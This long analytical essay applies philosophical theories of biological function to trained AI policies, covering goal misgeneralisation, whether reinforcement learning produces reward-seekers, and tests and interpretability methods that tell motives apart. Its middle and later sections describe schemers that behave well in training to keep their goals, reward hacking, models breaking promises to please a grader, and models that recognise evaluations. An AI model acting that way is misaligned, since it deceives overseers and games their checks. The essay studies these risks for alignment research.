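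Normal conditions differ from the training distribution. Millikan (2021), in *Biofunctions*, argues that we should describe a function, and the way a trait performs it, in the most general terms that explain the trait's success. In an example she takes from Sober, fruit flies evolve thicker skins after many generations in great heat. The skins would protect them from cold in the same way, so their function is insulation, not just protection from heat. Similarly, digesting a newly bred fruit is within the function of our digestive system. A new CoinRun level with the coin in its usual place is like the new fruit, because the policy gets through it the same way it got through the training levels. Normal conditions can also be missing during training. If the coin is somewhere else in 2% of the training levels, those levels lack the condition that makes going right a good way to reach the coin.

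In 1994 the anthropologist Dan Sperber drew a related distinction between the proper domain of a mental ability, which is what the ability has the function of handling, and its actual domain, which is whatever triggers it. Millikan mentions that grey squirrels flee from danger in zigzags, which works well against a heavier predator but badly against a car. In Sperber's terms, predators are the proper domain of this habit, but its actual domain also includes cars.

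### The moved coin and the upside-down view

To choose between the verdicts, we can ask three questions in order:

1. Did the policy produce the effect for which training selected its disposition?
2. If not, were the conditions that explained its past success present?
3. Has any new selection taken place since?

A policy has malfunctioned if it didn't produce the effect it was selected for even though the conditions for that effect were present, but it may be working as it should if they were absent. New selection can overturn either verdict, because we may then have to repeat the analysis with a different effect.

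When the coin is moved, the CoinRun policy runs past it, so it does not produce the selected effect. Going right used to earn rewards because the coin was at the right-hand end, but it no longer is. Nobody has trained the policy since, so it is working as it should in unsuitable conditions, like the hoverfly that chases a bird.

If a policy had instead learned from levels with coins in many places, its past rewards would have depended on turning towards the coin wherever it was. The same run past a coin in plain view would then be a fault in the policy.

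These verdicts assume that the function of going right is to reach the coin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case. Some bacteria use tiny internal magnets to swim down into sediment with little oxygen, and someone with a bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. The internal magnets have failed if their function is to direct the bacteria away from oxygen, but not if it is only to line the bacteria up with the local magnetic field. Likewise, if the habit's function were only to take the character to the right, the habit would not have failed.

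When Shah and colleagues turned the coloured-spheres policy's view upside down, it got stuck and did not visit the spheres in the right order. Its past success had depended on an upright view, so, like the CoinRun policy, it was working as it should in unsuitable conditions. This was a capability failure, because the policy could no longer use its skills, whereas the CoinRun policy kept its skills and showed goal misgeneralisation. Since neither policy was broken, the distinction between these two kinds of failure does not separate sound policies from faulty ones.

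Sperber's terms describe that distinction better. A level with a moved coin is inside the actual domain of the habit of going right but outside its proper domain, so the policy carries out the habit smoothly and ends up in the wrong place. The upside-down view seems to be largely outside even the actual domain of the policy's navigation habits, so those habits are of little use.

Whether failure on the flipped view is a malfunction also depends on what we count as part of the system. If someone mounts a robot's camera upside down, the robot is faulty, but its policy is not. Millikan thinks any line between an organism and its environment is arbitrary, because a beaver's genes, for example, produce its dam as much as they produce its teeth. The line is easier to draw for a robot, since a technician can replace the camera without changing the policy.

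### Can every failure be excused?

This way of excusing failures could go too far. Suppose the CoinRun policy jumps too short and lands in lava on an ordinary level with the coin at the end. No training level combined exactly this gap with this background, so one could say that the Normal conditions were missing. Every new situation differs in some way from all earlier successes, so if any difference excused a failure, no policy would ever malfunction.

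One reply is that a condition counts only if it helped to explain past reward. Millikan imagines that no female ever happened to cross a male hoverfly's retina at between 500 and 510 degrees per second. A rule with an exception for those speeds would fit every past success as well as the real rule does. But the exception did not help bring about those successes, so it is not part of the rule the male has the purpose of following. Similarly, a coat keeps its wearer warm because it is fur-lined, and its red color adds nothing to the explanation.

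Her argument is about rules, but we can apply it to conditions. If we replay the training levels with a different background and the policy does just as well, the background did not matter, so a new background does not stop a failure from counting as malfunction.

However, replays alone cannot settle whether a failure is a malfunction. If we widen a gap slightly and the policy falls in, the old width evidently mattered to its success. By this test, the fall would not count as a malfunction, and neither would a failure caused by any other such change. An undamaged policy could then malfunction only through bad luck in its random choices.

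Millikan requires explanations to be general, and the general explanation of the policy's rewards is that it cleared the gaps in its way and the coin lay at the end of its route. This explanation covers ordinary gaps, so misjudging one is the policy's own failure. Missing a coin in the middle of a level is not, because the explanation covers only coins at the end of the route.

The policy did not get coins simply because they were within reach. The policy that Armstrong and colleagues tested got hardly more randomly placed coins than a script that ignored them. If this more general explanation were right, moving the coin would not excuse the policy's failure to get it. "It clears gaps" has exceptions too, so we have to decide how many an explanation can tolerate. This leaves some borderline cases, but it does not excuse every failure.

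A failure can also be due to the policy itself even if every copy shares it. Millikan supposes that all male hoverflies have a blind spot for images that move at certain speeds. A male that stays put while a female passes through his blind spot behaves as every male would, but he still isn't doing what the mechanism is for. The same is true of a policy that misjudges an ordinary gap.

Damage to the policy does not excuse its failure either. Although every past success required intact parameters, Millikan excuses only things that fail "through no abnormality of their own". If a memory fault corrupts the parameters and the policy then falls into every gap, it has malfunctioned.

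### When a side effect becomes useful

A studio could use the CoinRun policy to check whether new levels are passable. It would then value the policy's arrival at the end wall, which was only a side effect in training. Gould and Vrba (1982) introduced the word "exaptation" for features that evolved for another use, or for none, and later became useful in a new role. One of their examples, from Darwin, is the unfused seams in young mammals' skulls, which help them through the birth canal. Young birds and reptiles have these seams too, though they only have to get out of an egg, so the seams did not evolve to make birth easier.

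Gould and Vrba reserve the word "function" for what selection built a feature to do, and call its other useful results "effects". In their terms, testing levels is an effect of the policy, so a policy that gets stuck on a passable level disappoints the studio but does not fail to perform a function of its own.

Later selection can change this. In Gould and Vrba's account of birds, feathers first evolved for warmth, then helped in catching insects, and finally served for flight. Selection modified the feathers and skeleton for the later uses, and those modifications were adaptations with their own functions. A new use can also leave the original feature unchanged. The black heron spreads its wings over shallow water to cast a shadow, which lets it see fish. The posture is an adaptation for fishing, but the wing seems no different from those of closely related species that do not fish this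 way, so it is an exaptation for casting shade. If the studio writes a program that runs the policy through each new level and records where it stops, the program corresponds to the posture, and the policy, which is unchanged, corresponds to the wing.

Keeping a policy in service may be a form of selection, like choosing among newly trained policies. If the studio keeps this policy over others because it reaches the end wall most often, then on Garson's definition the policy gains the function of reaching the end wall. If the studio has only one policy and never considers another, the policy is useful but doesn't gain a function this way.

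The status of the old function, reaching the coin, is less clear. On Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory, only recent selection determines function. If the studio's recent choices depended only on the end wall, the old function has lapsed, and running past a coin is no longer a failure.

Selection needs variation, but a released policy usually has none because every copy has the same parameters. Taken literally, the modern-history theory would therefore imply that a policy loses its functions some time after training. Peter Schwartz raised this problem for biological traits, and *The Continuing Usefulness Account of Proper Function* proposes a remedy. It requires that selection favoured the trait for an effect at some point, perhaps long ago, and that the effect has remained useful. On this account, a policy that still collects coins for someone who wants them would keep its function, while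 the studio's policy would lose it.

Millikan finds Schwartz's proposal sensible but would not always insist on it. When a human infant falls into very cold water, it stops breathing and goes into a kind of hibernation. This response may well have evolved to save lives. It rarely does so now, but she thinks it reasonable simply to say that it seldom performs its function. We could say the same of a policy that people keep for emergencies.

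### Learning after release

If a policy keeps learning after release, it will certainly undergo new selection, and we can calculate how the new selection overtakes the old. Suppose developers rewarded an assistant for correcting users' mistaken claims, and at release it corrects them 99% of the time. It then learns from users' clicks, which give agreement a reward of 1 and correction a reward of 0. Under the policy gradient rule with α = 1, the first update raises the score for agreeing by an average of only 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.01, because the assistant rarely agrees. If each update equals its exact average, the assistant becomes as likely to agree as to correct after a little over 50 updates.

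From the first update, the clicks strengthen agreement because it pleases users, so pleasing users becomes the function of agreement. Correcting users remains more common for a while, but only because of earlier rewards, so it is becoming vestigial, like an emu's wings.

Neander and Rosenberg deal with vestigial traits by dividing a line of descent at the points where selection for an effect starts and stops. The developers can do this precisely, because they can record when the reward changed. But the modern-history theory does not specify how many updates count as recent, so it gives no exact moment at which correcting loses its function.

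The assistant's training algorithm still strengthens whatever earns reward, but the habits it strengthens have new functions. Similarly, young sea otters learn to eat whatever their mothers eat, so one learns to collect sea urchins and another to collect abalones. Millikan says that the learning mechanism has the same function in both otters, and that the two habits have different functions derived from it.

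Such derived functions need not serve the purpose behind them. If a rat falls ill soon after eating soap, it will avoid the taste of soap afterwards, even if an infection caused the illness. For Millikan, avoiding soap is one of the rat's purposes, although it does nothing to protect the rat from poison. Similarly, an assistant's agreement can have the function of pleasing users even if the developers collected clicks to make the assistant more helpful.

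### Verdicts on the other accounts

The other accounts of function often give different verdicts on the same four cases.

| Case | Selected effect | Intended use | Present capacity | Best-fitting objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is somewhere else | Works as it should in unsuitable conditions | Faulty if its makers meant it for such levels | No failure if no part can steer to the coin | Succeeds at going right |
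| The view is upside down | Works as it should in unsuitable conditions | Misuse, unless its makers meant it to cope | Keeps its capacity, which needs an upright view | A mistake if rare; otherwise perhaps no objective fits |
| Users keep the policy for a side effect | New function if it outlasted rivals because of that effect | New function, from the users' plan | New function in the users' system | Same function as before |
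| The assistant learns to agree after release | New function for the habit of agreeing | Same function, so agreeing with errors is a failure | New function if agreeing helps to explain a new capacity | New function once agreement best explains its behaviour |

On the present-capacity account, whether the policy malfunctions when its view is upside down depends on which conditions the analyst chooses for assessing it. Millikan points out that a washing machine can clean clothes only with certain inputs, on a fairly level floor and in roughly the Earth's gravity. We cannot identify these conditions from the machine alone, and an analyst limited to its present capacities cannot appeal to its designers' intentions. Similarly, nothing in the policy's parameters marks an upright view as the right one.

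The accounts disagree most sharply about the assistant that learns to agree with users. A company that judged it by what the clicks now select for would see each update as an improvement, even as the assistant got worse at correcting mistakes, which was its intended aim.

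## Whether selection by reward produces a policy that pursues reward

Suppose an assistant is trained on users' clicks and learns to agree with their mistakes. The selected-effects theory implies that the function of agreeing is to please users, but the assistant may not be trying to please anyone. It may agree whenever a message sounds confident. Another assistant might predict which reply will earn a click and choose that one. If confident users always reward agreement, the two assistants send the same replies and earn the same reward.

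Only the second assistant is a reward-seeker, a policy that chooses actions because it expects them to bring high reward. Suppose the company announces that from Monday it will reward corrections instead. A reward-seeker that reads the announcement will start correcting people on Monday, while the other assistant will go on agreeing until new rewards change its habits. Both could still have the goal of reward in Butlin's sense, which depends on how they learned rather than on how they choose now.

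### Habits that reward leaves behind

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that reinforcement learning does not, in general, produce reward-seekers, which he summed up as "reward is not the optimisation target". The online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* asks for proofs or experiments showing which training methods this holds for.

Turner had in mind methods like the policy gradient rule, which make an action more likely if reward followed it. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the network is processing the rubbish, the bin and its own arm, so the update strengthens its tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. The network does not have to represent the button. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no tendency to press it, because pressing it has never brought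 a reward. It may even have a reason not to press it, since a robot that wants rubbish in the bin can predict that pressing the button would make it press the button more and clear up less.

Some theorems guarantee that a learning method will find the policy with the highest reward. They typically assume that the system keeps trying every action in every situation, and a real robot that did this would soon destroy itself.

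Selecting for reward need not produce a policy that pursues reward, because it also selects for anything that always goes with reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, a policy that aims to get rubbish into the bin scores as well as one that aims for the reward. Turner argues that if selection for high scores had to produce something that wants a high score, then natural selection, which favoured whatever left more descendants, would have made people want descendants above all. But people mostly want things like food and love, and many of them use contraception.

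The comparison with people is less clear for learning within a lifetime, where the brain has its own reward signals. Turner points out that people usually don't try to stimulate those signals directly, because they have come to care about other things, such as their dogs. Critics answer that this is weak evidence, since much of human motivation, such as the fear of death, may not come from reward learning. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes a puzzle about what reward corresponds to in people: it should be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be what a person is trying to achieve. If different things meet these two requirements, then the signal that trains us is not what we pursue, which is what Turner would expect.

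The rubbish robot is a favourable case for Turner because it starts training with no information about rewards. A language model's pre-training data includes text about reinforcement learning, so from the first episode the model may produce reasoning about what the grader will score highly. If that reasoning leads to a high score, the update strengthens it. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had overlooked this possibility.

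The robot's reward also always matches its task. When a reward differs from the task, a policy that works out what will earn reward can outscore one that just does the task. Some critics conclude that Turner's argument works only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly. That seems too strong, because training can't strengthen an exploit that the policy never tries, although a policy that reasons about its reward is more likely to try one.

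According to a reply in *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Turner's claim fails even for policy gradient methods because of meta-learning, in which training on many tasks produces a network that can itself learn during an episode. For example, a network that receives its latest reward as an input and has trained on thousands of sets of slot machines may learn to try each lever and settle on the one that pays best, even in a set it has never seen. However, access to rewards does not guarantee this. The coloured-spheres policy also observed its past rewards, but it kept following a misleading partner while its score fell.

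### Causes and effects of being selected

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris bring these arguments together in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an AI's decisions as jointly produced by many "cognitive patterns", computations that influence its actions, and ask how far each pattern's effects cause training to strengthen it. A motive is a pattern that favours actions predicted to bring about some result. They use motives to predict behaviour without assuming that any part of the network looks like one.

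Their main example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a reward model. In simplified form, the causal graph is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → long-term effects

A pattern has influence after release if it still shapes what the model does once people are using it. To estimate how strongly training favours a motive, we locate the motive's goal on the graph and ask whether pursuing that goal competently would increase the motive's influence after release. For example, if one test in ten contains a mistake, a model that aims to pass only the correct tests passes nine, while a model that will satisfy any test passes all ten, so training favours the second.

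The graph can also have side branches, such as a log file in which the computer records each reward. A model might want the number in this file to be high. If it can raise the number only by writing programs that pass more tests, doing so also raises its reward, and training strengthens the motive. If it can edit the file without changing the reward used in training, editing the file does not strengthen the motive. So whether training favours this motive depends on what the model can do.

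Mallen and Shlegeris identify three kinds of motivation that can earn maximum reward. Fitness-seekers want influence after release, or a close cause of it, and reward-seekers are the best-known example. Schemers want an outcome that their influence would bring about, such as more paperclips in the long run, so they seek influence as a means. The third kind is a mixture of narrower motives, such as satisfying tests and impressing the reward model, in proportions that happen to maximise reward. Some of these motives may operate only in certain contexts, and some may be simple rules, such as closing every bracket.

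Pursuing reward can mean several things. *Fitness-Seekers*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, distinguishes wanting reward over the whole episode from wanting a high return on the current action, which is the discounted sum of rewards from that point on. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.9 and a model can have either 7 points now or 10 points five steps later. A model that wants the most reward over the episode waits for the 10. Those later points add only 0.9⁵ × 10, or about 5.9, to the return on the current action, so a model that cares only about this return takes the 7. When the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, the two motives lead to the same choices.

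Developers could try to separate some of these motives with what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful in an isolated setting. A model that wants reward on the current episode accepts, even if it knows that developers will then try to train the tendency away. A model that wants influence refuses because accepting could end its influence, and a schemer has a similar reason to refuse. A model with a mixture of motives may accept or refuse, depending on which motives the offer triggers. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and Redwood Research thinks it may well not.

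The differences could matter much more after release. Almost any long-term goal is easier to achieve with power, so a schemer has a reason to seek it. A reward-seeker may keep acting as though it were in training, since that is when its actions can earn reward. A policy with a mixture of narrow motives might behave much as it did in training, or might not pursue anything consistently in unfamiliar situations.

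On the selected-effects theory, all these motives could have the same function. If training strengthened a wish for paperclips because it led the model to earn reward, then the wish has the function of earning reward, even though the model aims at paperclips. So even if we established that a policy's function is to obtain reward, we would not know which of these motives the policy has.

### Why one motive rather than another

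When several motives earn the highest reward, other influences determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris call these influences "implicit priors" and compare the outcome to Bayesian reasoning, which combines prior plausibility with evidence. They don't expect training to produce the best possible motives for earning reward, because it stops well before perfecting a model's behaviour. Many current models probably finish training without using tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them.

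The priors favour different motives. A single goal that applies everywhere may need fewer parameters than a long list of motives, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. There are also far more long-term goals that could lead to scheming than ways of wanting reward. But a schemer has to spend time working out why reward serves its goal, which a reward-seeker does not, and a simple habit can be faster than either. Pre-training on human text and the developers' own guidelines may make the intended motives especially easy to learn. Nobody has measured how strong these influences are, and the number of possible schemers matters only if training has a reasonable chance of arriving at each of them.

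Mallen and Shlegeris expect general motives to gain more from varied tasks, because each task can strengthen them. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a model can approach a task either by thinking about what the grader wants or by simply doing the task. At first, it thinks about the grader in 1% of attempts, earning an average reward of 0.9, while simply doing the task earns 0.6. Practice then steadily raises the reward for simply doing the task to 0.9 over 50 updates. If each approach has one adjustable score and every update equals its policy gradient average with α = 1, the model ends up thinking about the grader in about 1.2% of attempts.

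Now suppose the model trains on ten kinds of task, with 50 updates on each. Skill at one kind does not help with the others, but the habit of thinking about the grader carries over to all of them, so training on each task strengthens it a little. By the end of training, the model thinks about the grader in about 97% of attempts. The result would be different if ordinary skills carried over too, or if thinking about the grader didn't help. Mallen and Shlegeris also note that developers may use only a few kinds of reward, in which case one narrow motive for each kind could be enough.

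Researchers have begun to replace such guesses with measurements. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for working out which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The paper is a collaboration between Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research.

### When a means becomes an end

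A schemer may not remain one throughout training. It pursues reward because reward serves its long-term goal, and it would stop if it found a better way to reach that goal. If training never presents a better way, the reasoning that would lead it to stop is never useful. Redwood Research suggests that this reasoning may then gradually disappear, leaving a model that pursues reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. The policies that hoarded keys after running out of chests seem to have changed in a similar way, since keys had been useful only for opening chests.

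A reward function can itself treat means as ends. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, it should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream. An assistant that learns her preferences only from her choices may confuse these two motives.

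They show how badly this can turn out in a world with three states. The common state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt leads to an instrumental state, which has a reward of −1 and where the system can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward M, and from there the system returns to the common state.

Suppose M is 20 and ε is 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step. Suppose the designers use a proxy reward that gives the instrumental state 1 point instead of −1, because it is on the way to the goal. Under the proxy, a full cycle earns 21 points, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. The best policy under the proxy therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result.

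More generally, Marklund and colleagues consider proxies of the form

(1 − β)r + βV

Here r is the true reward and V is the value of a state, which includes the rewards people expect to follow it. The paper proves that in this example even a small β leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε small enough. It also shows how such a proxy could arise. People often prefer an option because of what they expect it to lead to, but a common method of learning rewards from choices assumes they judge only what they have seen. In the simplest case, where people compare single steps, the method learns V instead of r.

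A policy that stays in the instrumental state forever looks much like one that hoards useless keys. But the first policy is following its proxy reward perfectly, so its designers would have to correct that reward, whereas the reward in the keys game was already right.

### Selection by developers, reflection and culture

Developers also test a model before release, and often change its training when they dislike the results. To last, a motive must therefore lead to good test results as well as high reward. A reward-seeker that accepts the offer in an honest test is less likely to last, because its developers may retrain it. Mallen and Shlegeris hope this selection will favour the intended motives, but warn that it could also favour schemers and influence-seekers, which have a reason to look good in tests. Training directly against a test is particularly risky, because a reward-seeker may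 learn to disbelieve the offer.

Timing can matter too. If a model gets caught the first few times it tries an exploit, it may stop trying and so never discover a subtler version that would have earned more reward. The causal graph leaves this out because it represents training as one repeated episode.

In 2026 Mallen wrote that he should have said more about reflection. A capable model might think about its own motives and revise them, and he says this could become the main influence on such models' motives. He also expects culture to matter, as it does for people, whose motives depend heavily on ideas they pick up from others. The 2025 model already included a possible example, in which every running copy of an AI can read and write to the same memory. Notes that lead copies to write similar notes would spread, even if they had never earned a reward. These notes could have their own selected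 effects, which we could learn little about from the training reward.

### What reward hacking reveals about motives

Reward hacking, or earning reward in a way the designers did not intend, may not be good evidence that a model wants reward, because it could have other causes. The boat that circled for points could have done so by habit. A coding model that writes the expected answers into its program may want reward, or may only want to pass tests. Mallen and Shlegeris mention another possibility, that training has led it to believe its developers want programs like that.

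Anthropic researchers produced a model that tries to hack its reward when it writes code but behaves as its developers intend in ordinary chats. A mixture of context-dependent motives would explain this well. A general drive for reward could also explain it if good behaviour earns reward in chats, and a schemer might behave well there to avoid notice.

Researchers can test whether a model pursues reward itself by changing what it believes about the reward. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes such an experiment on saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers trained these versions further on invented documents about what the grader rewards, then gave them a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to their supervisor.

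| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version often stated the reason for its choice in its written reasoning. The researchers also tested gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, before and after training it to hack rewards. On average, beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33% and the reward-hacking version's by 86%. In an online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking*, one of the researchers explains that they changed the models' beliefs through training because a model's awareness of cues in the prompt might otherwise distort the results.

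This is much better evidence of reward-seeking than reward hacking alone. A fixed habit of completing tasks, or of keeping promises, would not depend so heavily on what the grader rewards. But the experiment does not show why the late version tries to satisfy the grader. It may be pursuing reward for its own sake, the influence that reward brings, or another goal that this influence would help it achieve.

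A policy can also pursue reward but misjudge what earns it. OpenAI describes models that reason at length about how someone will test or grade them. In a test where the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions, a model may correctly recognise that the test is about alignment, but wrongly conclude that following every instruction will earn reward.

Some models also consider how a reward will change them. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, found this in records of standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3. The model occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce a bad action and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to prompt such reasoning.

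A model that wanted only reward on the current episode would have no reason to care about later behaviour, but a schemer would, because it could behave well in training to protect its goals and pursue them after release. In these examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that the goals it was protecting were the ones its developers wanted, so the same reasoning could come from the intended motives. Højmark and Newman think it most likely grew out of reward-seeking and elaborate reasoning about tests during reinforcement learning. If so, a tendency that began as a way to earn reward now sometimes leads the model to consider goals other than reward.

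OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. Sometimes the model considered what training might reinforce and went ahead anyway. At other times it asked for its output to be excluded from training, or even for a negative reward. A model pursuing a high score on the current episode would have no obvious reason to ask for a low one. The request makes sense if the model is trying to make later versions behave well, but it could also be a habit that training strengthened because graders rewarded it.

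## What behavioural tests and inspection of the network can settle

A model that asks for a negative reward may be trying to improve later versions of itself or acting out of habit. Both explanations predict more such requests, so observing them would not show which is correct. Researchers need to test the model in a situation where the explanations predict different behaviour, or find out what produces the requests inside the network.

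### When behaviour fits more than one reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two reasons why the answer may not be unique. They assume that the agent behaves optimally for a reward function that gives each state a number, and that this function stays the same when an experimenter changes the environment.

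Representational unidentifiability arises when two reward functions produce the same behaviour in every possible environment. Suppose an environment has only two rooms, and the reward for each step is 1 in the room with a coin and 0 in the room with only a wall. If we double both rewards and add 3, they become 5 and 3, but the best behaviour is the same however we arrange the doors. Amin and Singh prove that this holds for any positive multiple and any added constant. They treat such functions as one function in different units.

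This ambiguity is harmless because the coin room is better on either scale. But the proof applies to a process that never ends. In the maze game, reaching the cheese ends the episode, so adding 3 points to every step would reward the policy for staying away from the cheese.

No experiment can strictly exclude a reward function that gives both rooms the same value, because it makes every behaviour optimal, including going to the coin every time. Amin and Singh set this possibility aside. The agents-and-devices calculation would instead make it improbable, since an agent that chose between the rooms at random would pick the coin 20 times in a row only about once in a million.

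Experimental unidentifiability arises when the environment gives the agent no chance to reveal which state it prefers. Suppose every action in the coin room takes the agent to the wall room, and the door locks behind it. The agent ends up in the wall room whichever room it values more. If it can instead move freely between the rooms, and it always returns to the coin room and stays there, it must value the coin room at least as much as the wall room.

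An experimenter who could connect the states in any way could recover the whole reward function, apart from its units. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states. For each remaining state, it then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the agent is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each choice halves the range of possible values, so seven choices determine the state's value to within 0.01.

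Trained policies violate the assumptions behind this method. The CoinRun policy sometimes falls into lava by mistake, which would count as a preference for lava under this method. The experimenter's list of states also has to include whatever the policy responds to. If the list describes places only by whether they contain a coin or a wall, the method cannot reveal a preference for the right-hand side of the level.

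### What past behaviour allows us to predict

We may not need an agent's complete reward function to predict what it will do next. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask which actions we can rule out in a new environment after watching an agent in an old one. They assume the agent has an internal model of causes and effects, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility according to that model. They also assume the agent is "grounded", meaning that its model correctly predicts the results of every action in the old environment. The observer can see those results, including the utility, but not the model.

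Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. Two-fifths of its patients have good blood pressure, and for them A always works and B works half the time. The AI will now treat people who also take a second drug, which gives them all good blood pressure.

We cannot tell which treatment the AI will choose. The other three-fifths of the original patients had poor blood pressure, so the observations don't show how the AI expects such people to respond once their blood pressure is good. It may expect A to work for between 40% and 100% of the new patients, and B for between 20% and 80%. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that both fit everything the observer has seen. In one, A works for 80% of the new patients and B for 20%, while in the other, A works for 40% and B for 80%.

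In simple cases like this one, where a treatment either works or doesn't, we can rule out B exactly when

P_A(z, success) + P_B(z, failure) > 1

Here z is the condition imposed by the new environment, good blood pressure. P_A(z, success) is the probability, in the old environment, that a patient who receives A has good blood pressure and recovers. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so we cannot rule out B. Suppose instead that 90% of the original patients had good blood pressure, and that 80% of all patients given A both had good blood pressure and recovered, compared with 20% of those given B. The sum would then be 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The AI must expect A to work for at least 80% of the new patients and B for at most 30%, so it will choose A.

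An agent's behaviour therefore remains predictable when the new condition was already common and one action was clearly better under it. Bellot and colleagues prove that this criterion is necessary as well as sufficient, so under their assumptions no other analysis of the same observations could rule out more actions. Observing the agent in several environments can narrow the range of actions it might take. But if the agent learns that something has changed and the observer has no idea what, the observer can't rule out any action.

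Knowing how the old environment worked also helps. In the medical example, some hidden factor might affect both blood pressure and recovery, so the results for patients with good blood pressure may not carry over to the rest. If a program places the coin at random in 2% of CoinRun levels, no hidden factor links its position to the rest of the level. Results from those levels are then a fair guide to other levels with the coin in similar places.

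These bounds depend on knowing the agent's utility, but a trained policy may have learned a proxy for it. Bellot and colleagues consider a medical AI that has its own measure of health. If we know nothing about how that measure relates to the recorded one, we can't predict anything. Suppose we know that when the recorded measure indicates health, the AI's measure agrees at least 90% of the time. The AI might then expect B to beat A by as much as 0.64, compared with 0.4 when it uses the recorded measure.

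A proxy that closely tracks the reward in training therefore limits what the agent might do only in conditions that training included. In CoinRun, going right tracked the reward very closely, but the coin was always at the right end of the level during training, so the bounds don't rule out any action when the coin is elsewhere.

### Tests that separate the candidates

Experimenters can rarely change an environment freely. When only some environments are available, Amin and Singh suggest choosing the one that would eliminate the most reward functions in the worst case. For example, if eight reward functions are equally plausible, a test eliminates four of them whatever the result when four imply one action and four imply another, but it may eliminate only one when seven imply the same action.

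Suppose a user asks an assistant about a loan plan that contains an error, and this user rewards agreement. The assistant's function might be to help, to agree with the user, to say yes to whatever anyone asks, or to seek a high rating. These possible functions predict different replies to different versions of the request.

| What the user does | Helping | Agreeing | Saying yes | Seeking a high rating |
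|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks it to confirm that the plan is sound | Points out the error | Confirms the plan | Confirms the plan | Confirms the plan |
| Says there is surely no mistake and asks if there is one | Says there is one | Says there is none | Says there is one | Says there is none |
| Asks it to confirm the plan, and adds that an accountant will check and rate the reply | Points out the error | Confirms the plan | Confirms the plan | Points out the error |

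The plain request for confirmation only distinguishes helping from the other three functions. The question about a mistake and the mention of an accountant together distinguish all four from one another.

The test must also leave the assistant's abilities intact. If the assistant confirms the plan, it may have missed the error. Researchers can check this by giving it the same calculation in a separate conversation, with no hint of what the user hopes to hear. If it finds the error there but still confirms the plan for the hopeful user, inability is a poor explanation. In a game, the equivalent check is a level that looks as unusual as the test level but in which every candidate goal requires the same route. A policy that gets lost there may have gone the wrong way in the test for the same reason.

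Other proxies may also fit the results. An assistant that points out the error in all three conversations may be helping, or it may find fault with every plan. Testing it on a plan without errors would distinguish these possibilities. Researchers can look for other proxies in the training record, since any feature that nearly always accompanied reward is a candidate. In CoinRun, the end wall was one such feature, and making it permeable showed that the policy was not heading for it.

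It is harder to identify the function of a policy that recognises tests. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports cases in which the language model Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Suppose one assistant always helps and another helps only when it believes it is in a test. They behave identically in every test that the second assistant recognises, so more such tests can't distinguish them. Researchers would have to make the tests indistinguishable from ordinary use, change what the model believes about its situation, or examine the network.

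### Locating a target and moving it

When a policy navigates a maze, researchers can compare the activity inside its network to a map of the maze. Mini and colleagues did this with the policy that sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Its network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In 11 of these channels, they found high values wherever the cheese was.

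This match does not show that the network uses the channels to choose its moves. To test this, Mini and colleagues ran the network on one maze but replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. They measured the effect at the fork where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. The replacement changed the most likely move in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the policy mainly through the position of the cheese, though they also carry some other information.

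The researchers could also redirect the policy by raising just one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network, in a single channel. The policy then often headed for the corresponding part of the maze. They scored how likely it was to go straight to a chosen square and averaged the scores over all the squares in small mazes. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must track it too.

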